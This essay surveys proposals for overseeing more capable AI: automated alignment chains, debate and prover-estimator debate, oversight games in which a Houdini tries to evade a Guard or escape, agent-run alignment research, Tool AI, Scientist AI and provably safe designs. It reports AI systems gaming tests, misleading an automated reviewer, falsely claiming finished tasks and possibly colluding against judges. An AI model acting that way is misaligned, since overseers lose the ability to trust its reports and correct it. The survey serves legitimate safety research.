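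Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticise the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, but call it a leading proposal for aligning a superintelligence. As they describe it, developers first build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests for alignment research, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). The agents then help collect evidence about the next generation of agents, and people hand over more of the research each time. Once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over the main responsibility for the research.

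Anthropic has begun to try parts of this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that a shortage of human researchers now holds back alignment work. They want AI to take the well-specified problems so that people can work on vaguer ones that need human judgement.

The plan is mainly about checking the next AI, and only then about checking what it invents. Both tasks depend on a weaker judge's ability to tell good work from bad when a stronger system produced it.

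### How a weaker judge could decide

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. No short calculation shows that an invention like the nitrogen-fixing microbe will be harmless in a forest.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for cases of this sort. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards whichever system won. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with a long and complicated change to a computer program:

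1. One AI writes the change.
2. A second AI, acting as reviewer, claims that a particular function gives the wrong value for a particular input.
3. The first AI defends the function by tracing what it does with that input, step by step.
4. The reviewer picks a single step, which calls on a library of existing code, and claims that the library does not behave as the first AI says.
5. The first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one in the documentation.
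6. A person looks up which version the company runs, and decides the debate.

The person judging never has to understand the whole program, because a dispute can be narrowed quickly to one small part of it. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The challenger says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so after 20 rounds only one is left, and the judge can check it by hand.

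Debate is supposed to favour honesty because a false conclusion must depend on a false step, and the opponent earns a reward for finding it. For example, the AGI might claim that its microbe cannot survive in forest soil. The opposing system might answer that the AGI's calculation assumes the soil is more acidic than it is in the nearest forest, and an official could measure the soil's acidity to check.

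But a debate can reveal only what at least one of the debaters knows or can work out. If neither suspects that the microbe will harm a forest after twenty years, neither will mention it. An honest opponent could still point out that nobody has evidence about the microbe's long-term effects, and the judge could withhold approval for that reason.

### Experiments with debate

The early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. A biologist who asks an AGI to explain its own microbe is using consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three such studies from 2023 and 2024. When the experimenters gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. In the study where people played the consultant, judges made many of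 their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

Two papers from 2026 take this further, but they are hard to reconcile. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a weaker judge scores a stronger model's answer more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy or seeing the answer alone, and finds that debate helps.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to judge. The researchers wanted to rule out judges who already knew the answers, so that they could attribute any improvement to the debate. People improved their judgements, but weaker AI models did not.

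The result is encouraging for the first link of the chain, where a person is the judge, but discouraging for the later links, where AI systems would do most of the judging. The two papers' results may differ partly because one compares debate with other ways of informing a judge, while the other tests whether judges correct themselves on unfamiliar material. An AGI's inventions would also be unfamiliar, so the less favourable result seems more relevant.

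### Ten links at 95%

Bowkis and colleagues call the first agent in the chain Agent 0, its successor Agent 1, and so on up to a superintelligence. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to do the research needed to align it.

The chain of checks holds only if every link does. If there are ten links, each holds with probability 0.95, and failures are independent, the whole chain holds with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. To raise that to 0.95, each link would have to hold with a probability of about 0.995.

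The answer changes if failures are not independent. Suppose a link can break only because of a flaw in a training method that all ten agents share, and there is a 5% chance that the flaw exists. Then either all the links break or none do, and the chain holds with probability 0.95. At the other extreme, if at most one link could ever fail, the ten 5% risks would add up and the chain would hold with probability 0.50.

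Shared errors improve the odds only in this calculation, which fixes each link's chance of failure in advance. They do harm when people use several checkers so that one can catch what another misses. Three checkers that each miss a flaw 5% of the time will all miss it about once in 8,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 20 if they have the same blind spot.

Repairs between links make the chain much more likely to hold. If developers notice and fix half of all failures before they build the next agent, each link's risk falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chain holds with probability 0.78. If they fix nine failures in ten, the probability rises to 0.95. But an agent with the same fault as its predecessor will have trouble noticing the failure, so shared errors take away much of the benefit of repair.

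Nobody has measured the real figure for a link, and it would probably vary along the chain. Later links might well be weaker because people would understand less of the evidence.

### When the gap widens

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well oversight works at different gaps in ability. They set AI models against one another in games in which a Guard oversees and a Houdini tries to defeat the oversight. They measured skill with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The Guard has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind.

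A model's skill at a particular game may not improve at the same rate as its general ability. In noughts and crosses, for example, a model below some level of general ability cannot play at all, and one above some higher level has nothing left to learn. The researchers therefore rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, and compared these ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on models' answers. They then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

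| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge tries to pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to prevent an AI's escape in a role-played story | 9.4% |

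These figures already assume that the Guards use a chain with the number of steps that gives them the best odds. The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate's rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is almost no better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US requirement that aircraft have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours.

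The trends with capability are more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, but mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

Under some conditions in the mathematical model, a chain of several small steps raises the Guard's chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. But if the Houdini has the advantage even when both sides are equally capable in general, a single step is best. So the plan's prospects depend partly on whether checking an AGI's inventions is a contest that favours the checker.

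The games are a rough guide to that. The researchers told the models to deceive, instead of studying models that had become deceptive in training. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from escaping, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The estimates treat the steps as separate, although Engels and colleagues acknowledge that failures might compound from one step to the next. They also note that a society might have to go through such a process repeatedly. If each complete chain independently held with probability 0.60, two in a row would both hold with probability 0.36.

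### AI systems that do alignment research

Another approach is to get good work from a strong system without judging each piece of it. In weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn the task the labels were meant to teach without copying the weak model's mistakes.

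Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% right if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% right after training on the weak teacher's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Wen and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways of doing this. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes this as a dramatic improvement, but both the weak teacher and the strong student were small models. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5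 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also exploited statistical shortcuts in the maths and coding questions that let them predict the right labels without solving the problem they had been set.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied a similar method to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, power-seeking, and revealing private information. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small model. Each trial had about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and gave a method zero if any benchmark did not improve. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

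The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat it as a direct comparison, and that researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas. The result does show that agents can try far more methods than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the human researchers.

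One experiment came close to being a real link in the chain. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised the model's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but the two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability. Sonnet 5 also worked towards the same automated test that produced the final score, and that test covered only ten known problems.

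The study used failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to work towards when a new or rare failure has no benchmark. They also expect some serious failures to appear only during tasks that last for days. Each trial would then take far longer, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. Inventions may have the same problem. Agents could quickly improve a microbe's score on a test of river pollution, but only if someone had thought to create that test.

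### Arguments too long to refute

Debate has a weakness that researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many difficult parts that its opponent cannot find the false one.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,051 is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Its opponent searches, finds 83, and wins. Now suppose the number has several hundred digits. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime, but there is no known way to find its factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater knows that one of the ranges must contain a factor, but not which one. It has to choose a range to challenge more or less at random, and will probably choose one where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

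Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that this problem arose naturally in earlier experiments. An AGI defending its microbe might similarly produce a safety argument thousands of pages long with a mistake that no critic could locate.

One solution, from 2024, requires the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge. For a computer program, they must document how and why every part works, which gives up most of debate's efficiency.

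Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the critic no longer has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover's reward depends on how large an error it shows in the estimator's probability.

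In the example of the large number, suppose that one of 100 ranges contains a factor. The estimator gives each range a 1% chance of containing it. The prover has not found the factor either, so it will almost certainly pick a range without one, and the estimate for that range will be wrong by only one percentage point. If the prover does the same at the next stage, the error will be about a hundredth of a point. The dishonest prover therefore earns almost nothing, even though the estimator never had to find the factor.

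Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to its smaller claims and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts produce only small doubts about its conclusion. They define stability with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε.

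For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these favorable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten parts is false is more fragile, with ρ = 10. The method saves work over reading the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts. Many safety arguments for inventions are fragile in this way, so the method saves no work on them. The microbe, for instance, is safe only if it does not pollute rivers, harm fungi, pass its genes to other organisms, and so on.

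The method rejects true arguments that are unstable, so the company would lose some good microbes. That is better than accepting a bad one if nobody can recall it. Computation is another limit. The bound on the estimator's work includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts into which each claim divides. That factor is 128 for two parts and more than ten billion for ten.

The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability wrongly. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. This can be read as a success for checking, since they found it before anyone depended on the method. But it also shows that specialists can publish a flawed proof, even when they are writing about how to catch errors in arguments.

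### Shared blind spots

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every AI helper is honest. They worry about research that lacks clear standards of success and that people are systematically bad at judging, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about an AI's behaviour in the world. They expect AI systems to make mistakes in such work, and people to miss those mistakes more often than they miss mistakes made by humans.

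Human reviewers can miss mistakes in AI systems' research partly because developers train these systems on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is a test. Reviewers will also have to hurry if they face a very large number of papers.

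Even correct papers can mislead people in combination. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing forms of debate have no good way to combine such evidence. Irving, who helped to invent debate, is one of those colleagues.

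Scientists have often shared an error for decades. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Their mistake did little harm, but the builders of a superintelligence might not survive being wrong for that long.

There is some evidence that AI systems overlook their own errors. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) finds that agents that reviewed their own work mostly gave themselves 4 or 5 on the rating scale, even when they had failed. A separate overseer was better at telling good work from bad and corrected more errors. This supports answering the objection by using checkers that differ from the inventor, although the systems with several agents took 13 times as long to respond.

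Real diversity may be hard to obtain. Besides sharing training methods, companies may all derive their systems from a very small number of base models, as Amodei points out. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and checked them for cheating. The checks flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. The figure includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised.

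Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test the problem. Researchers could give non-experts an AI helper and a question that experts can already answer, and see whether the helper leads them to the right conclusion. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers while another tried to find them with AI help. Such tests would show which errors get through, at least on problems easy enough that somebody still knows the answer.

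### A dishonest helper

The chain also needs its first helper, Agent 0, to be honest. If Agent 0 is scheming, it could sabotage the research on Agent 1, and the later checks would be based on false evidence.

The usual safeguard in debate is to reward each system for exposing the other. This assumes that both want to win, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Two copies of one model would have an obvious opportunity to do so if they shared an aim that mattered more to them than winning.

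A better reply is that people can choose a first helper weak enough for them to check without AI assistance. Bowkis and colleagues say that misbehaviour in present models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. But such models are not especially trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues cite company documents reporting that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. Developers would have to remove this behaviour without just teaching the models to hide it.

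Honest AI systems might also be unable to prevent the harm they detect. Amodei warns that a small number of misaligned systems could use technologies that favour attack over defence, and that good AI systems would not always be able to stop them. A trusted AI might correctly conclude that the microbe would ruin forests, but its warning would help little if another company had already released the microbe.

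## The case for AI that proposes inventions but does not act

Under the plan for trusted checkers, the inventing AI may be an agent with aims of its own, and the checkers try to catch it if it cheats. Some researchers would rather not build such an agent. They think people could get new drugs, materials and microbes from AI systems that only answer questions, propose designs or do one limited job, while people decide what to build.

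Aguirre gives the simplest version of the argument. He objects to AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, but a system can have one or two of these properties without much danger. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist is highly intelligent but can do nothing else. A chatbot that discusses any subject but waits for the next question has generality and little autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for powerful systems that do not combine all three properties and that people can control in proportion to their power.

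A tool might output a diagnosis, a protein or a design for a microbe, and people would choose what to do with it. Aguirre claims that tools could provide all the benefits of the technologies people hope to get from AGI. He would have governments cap the computation that companies use to train and run AI, so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast. Developers who combined the three properties in one system would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits.

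He also expects people to combine tools into larger systems under human oversight, which makes the boundary harder to enforce. A company could connect a chatbot, a protein designer and a program that runs laboratory robots, and the combined system might have all three properties even though no single part does. Regulators would have to monitor which systems companies connect as well as which ones they train.

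### Many services in place of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that even superhuman research doesn't require an AGI agent. He calls his alternative comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is an example. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can extend itself to any task without containing a system with an open-ended goal.

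Drexler describes how such services might design something. Applied to the microbe, the work would go roughly like this:

1. One system discusses with the biologists, in ordinary language, what they want.
2. Another turns the discussion into technical requirements, such as how much nitrogen the crop needs.
3. A third generates candidate microbes, simulates them, scores them, and tries again.
4. Further systems screen the best candidates and compare them with competing designs.
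5. People decide whether to build one, and experience in the field informs later designs.

None of these systems is designed to improve itself or to bring about some state of the world. A component that did work beyond its task would be less efficient, so Drexler expects developers to remove it.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to Nate Soares's worry that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He replies that nobody would sensibly organise medical research as a single task for a single system. Different systems could run experiments, model cells and manage projects. Patients, doctors, regulators and legislatures would keep their roles, and the law already requires human oversight of much of this work.

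Drexler also denies that oversight must slow AI development. He says people can set objectives and watch for trouble from outside the process by which AI improves AI, without approving each step. But he limits this claim to basic AI technology, and writes that many products that affect the world directly will need extensive human involvement. The microbe is such a product, so the company would still have fifty designs waiting for biologists who can review only one.

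### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio traces the danger to the way companies train models on human writing and human approval, which may teach them human drives or a habit of pleasing people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data. Another part uses those theories to answer questions, and gives each answer a probability and an explanation.

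Considering several theories makes the system more cautious. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to a theory under which the microbe has a 1% chance of ruining forests, and 30% to a theory under which the chance is 40%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 13%, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would report 1%.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictions are also enough to design experiments. An ordinary program could compare the theories' predictions for each possible trial and pick the trial on which they differ most. If both theories predict the same result in a greenhouse but different results in a forest, the company should test the microbe in an isolated plot of forest soil.

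*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) makes the formal case and describes two main ways to keep the predictor honest. The first is to teach it the difference between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true", as LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, puts it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The predictor then explains what people write instead of adopting their goals. The second is never to reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Those events may enter the data for a later training run, but they play no part in selecting the current predictor.

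Separate code that people can audit carries out any actions, such as searching the internet. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the risk of some harm its designers have specified. It measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. If the limit on the increase were 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, since that would raise the log-odds by about 0.7.

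The main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose answers would raise the risk too far even with the guardrail in place. That chance is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

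Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for such harm to occur. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. They call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

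The illustration depends entirely on the errors being independent, though. One mistaken belief about how people become dependent on a chatbot could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share might then be closer to one in 100. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute R or C directly. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones, but this search could only refute a claim that R is small. Their fallback requires neither quantity. With enough computing power, the predictor would approach the answers that its data and starting assumptions justify, and it would be safe if a guardrail using those answers was safe.

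### Designs that come with a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a more demanding approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that an output meets the specification according to the model.

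For the microbe, the specification might require a probability of at least 99.99% that nitrate in every river stays below the limit for drinking water. The system would output a design and its proof, and could not put anything into use without the proof. People would write the specification and decide whether to build what passed. This is a more ambitious version of the checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove harmless.

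### What exists in late 2026

| Design | Already in use or published | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Narrow scientific programs; chatbots that only answer | Caps and liability rules to keep the three properties apart |
| Comprehensive AI services | Many separate services, such as translation | A set that covers all research with no agent in charge |
| Scientist AI | A mathematical argument with stated conditions | A complete design, trained at the scale of the leading models |
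| Guaranteed safe AI | Proofs about some software and small control systems | World models good enough for living things or whole societies |

AI systems can already propose useful experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several of these systems, though the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Zitnik wants scientists to choose which experiments to pursue, but she expects agentic methods to do part of the reasoning, so these successes don't show that a system without agency could do as well.

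Scientist AI is at a much earlier stage. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they give no finished algorithm for it. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts LawZero's funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says $40 million. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale.

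### The biologist as the system's hands

Suppose a predictor gives the company a gene sequence, and the company's biologists build the microbe without being able to work out what all the genes do. The microbe ends up in the field even though the system has taken no action. Drexler accepts the premise of this objection, that systems that only answer questions, known as oracles, inevitably affect the world through their clients, so the line between an oracle and an agent can blur. Bostrom had warned that an oracle might recruit people as unwitting tools.

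In reply, Drexler proposes changing what developers train an adviser to do. Suppose that a microbe would be worth 10 points to farmers if the company built it and nothing otherwise. The company would accept an honest description with probability 0.5 and an exaggerated one with probability 0.9. An adviser trained to get results would average 5 points from honesty and 9 from exaggeration, so it would exaggerate. Now suppose that developers train the adviser to maximise the result *assuming that* the company accepts. It would score 10 points either way, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating. It could then offer several options with their drawbacks and risks, and leave the choice to people.

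This removes one motive for manipulation, and Scientist AI is meant to remove all motives. If either approach works, biologists who build a design they don't understand are at least not carrying out an AI's hidden plan, which is a real advantage over using an agent that might have one. But Drexler notes that his method does nothing to make the options themselves good, and a design can be dangerous even when nobody intends harm.

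Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theorem measures danger against what the available data support, and they exclude mistakes caused by a lack of data. If nobody has spent twenty years studying the microbe in forests, a predictor can underestimate the damage and still count as safe.

Such mistakes are more likely to matter when a service searches through many designs. Suppose it generates a million designs for microbes, of which 100 are safe and the rest have a hidden fault. The predictor approves all the safe ones and mistakes one faulty design in 1,000 for a safe one. It will approve 100 safe designs and about 1,000 faulty ones, so only about 9% of the approved designs will be safe. The biologists would then build mostly faulty microbes, even though no agent chose that outcome.

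Proponents reply that people could ask a Scientist AI to justify each step of its reasoning, and that the probability it reports should reflect its uncertainty about forests. Drexler would have other systems look for failure modes, report them to users and regulators, and monitor the product after release. Aguirre's caps on computation would slow the flow of designs, which might give the biologists time to read them. These measures would help, but monitoring a microbe after release is of little use if nobody can recall it. The guardrail also depends on withholding an answer being the cautious choice, which it might not be in a famine.

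The biologists' decision is a safeguard only if they can refuse a design for good reasons. A company could require that the biologists understand a design before they build it, or at least that they can recall the product. Without a rule like this, they contribute only their approval and labor.

A system without aims does not restrain its owners either. Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse outside their argument, and Bengio has warned that even a safe method could be misused in the wrong hands, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). A state that owned an honest predictor could ask it which microbe would ruin a neighbour's harvest. The guardrail might withhold the answer, but the state would choose which harms the guardrail looked for.

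### A proof about the model

If biologists cannot understand a design, they might rely on a proof instead. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who have high hopes for this approach, argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI will soon find proofs that are too hard for people to find but that a simple program can check. No system can do what is mathematically impossible, however intelligent it is, so people could rely on a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Drexler similarly writes in *AI Prospects* that "we don't have to" trust entities smarter than us.

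Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs are about symbols and are unlikely to provide strong guarantees about the physical world. The threats people fear most, such as engineered organisms, involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. A proof about a particular case would also need measurements of its starting conditions that nobody could realistically make.

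Suppose a verifier proves that the microbe dies without a nutrient that only farmers supply. The proof assumes that wild soil does not contain the nutrient. If a fungus in some forest produces it, the theorem is still true, but the microbe survives there. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in the description of the soil.

Defenders of the approach can answer that a model need not be exact. An engineer who shows that a bridge will stand assumes heavier traffic and weaker steel than she expects. If the real world is no worse than the model assumes, the conclusion holds. AI systems could also look for inventions that are easy to prove safe, rather than invent freely and try to prove them safe afterwards.

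This answer is strongest for software and computer hardware, which people build to follow a specification. For a new organism, people may not know how wide the range should be. A range wide enough to allow for what they don't know might rule out every microbe that spreads by itself and allow only versions that die after one season. That may well be the right result, because the original would be so hard to recall. But the approach would then protect people mainly by having them reject inventions they could not describe.

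### From tools to agents

A company that keeps its AI from acting may lose business to one that doesn't. Gwern Branwen made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that an AI that acts is better at getting things done, because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step. He argued that it also learns better, because the skills it uses to choose actions help it choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. If he is right about learning, AIs that only propose inventions will fall behind at inventing too.

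Zitnik partly supports this second reason. In mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no effort, systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In medicine, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, so she wants AI that learns from results over days to months. A Scientist AI would learn from experiments more slowly, because the rule that keeps it from learning to steer the world would also make it wait for its next training run.

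AI companies have mostly chosen to build agents. According to Infobae, Bengio thinks most leading laboratories are under pressure to make immediate profits and cut costs. Aguirre points to the share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output that companies would win by replacing workers. A tool that needs a worker to approve its output saves less on wages.

Drexler grants that competition will favour direct AI control where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. He thinks strategic decisions are different, because leaders have time to consider them and a system that could make excellent decisions could equally suggest excellent options. Releasing a self-spreading microbe is a strategic decision, and a board could take a week over it. But a company would have every reason to automate the thousands of smaller, non-strategic choices that lead to the microbe, such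 as which strain to test next. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists important questions he says little about, including when people would want agents. Drexler himself expects competition to reward advice that appeals to clients over advice that serves them, unless this pressure is effectively countered.

As a fallback, Bengio proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail on the agents that companies build anyway. TRT World reports that he told the Guardian the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to either keep up with an industry that, by Aguirre's account, invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or persuade it to adopt LawZero's method.

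Aguirre doesn't expect tools to win in an open market. His liability rules would make it expensive to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and his caps would make the most powerful systems that combine them illegal. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, but he says the political will is missing.

The tools would also make agents easier to build. Drexler accepts that a full set of AI services could include building an AGI agent for anyone who asked, unless someone prevented it. He expects people to have superhuman advice and security services by then, which could limit what such an agent could do. People would have to put those defences in place before anyone ordered an agent.

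## The case that institutions can control inventions when they are put to use

The security services Drexler hopes for would stand outside the AI and limit what it could do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most control over AI to come from outside it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a superintelligence in the making. The journalist Derek Thompson writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that they group it with electricity, the car and the internet. They compare its importance to that of the industrial revolution.

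Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They state this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in 2025 to clear up misreadings of the essay. An AGI's design for a nitrogen-fixing microbe hurts nobody while it sits in a file. Many people can block the microbe before it is used in a field, and a faster AGI does not remove them.

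### Why electricity took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor start from studies of earlier technologies, which separate invention, application and diffusion. In invention, scientists discover a principle, such as electromagnetism. In application, engineers turn it into products, such as motors and lamps. In diffusion, firms, states and households start using those products. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion into early adoption, when individual users learn what a product is good for, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit it.

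In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan describes how factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator, and gained little. They benefited more when they realised they could take power wherever they needed it and arrange the building around an assembly line. The change took 40 years, because it also required new training, new ways of hiring and new labour laws. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

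Every delay of this kind gives somebody a chance to control how an invention is used. A regulator can refuse a licence, an insurer can refuse cover, a firm can require an employee to sign off each decision, and a court can make the firm pay if the employee signs carelessly. Medicine already has several of these checks. The guide lists malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons doctors are unlikely to hand their decisions to a chatbot. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023.

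Access to a technology can spread much faster than its use. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, according to the guide. Part of the reason may be that users know how reliable the models are, which benchmark scores leave out. An AI agent that gets 70% of tasks right might always succeed on the same 70%, so a firm could give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it useless for most unsupervised work. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability separately for models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

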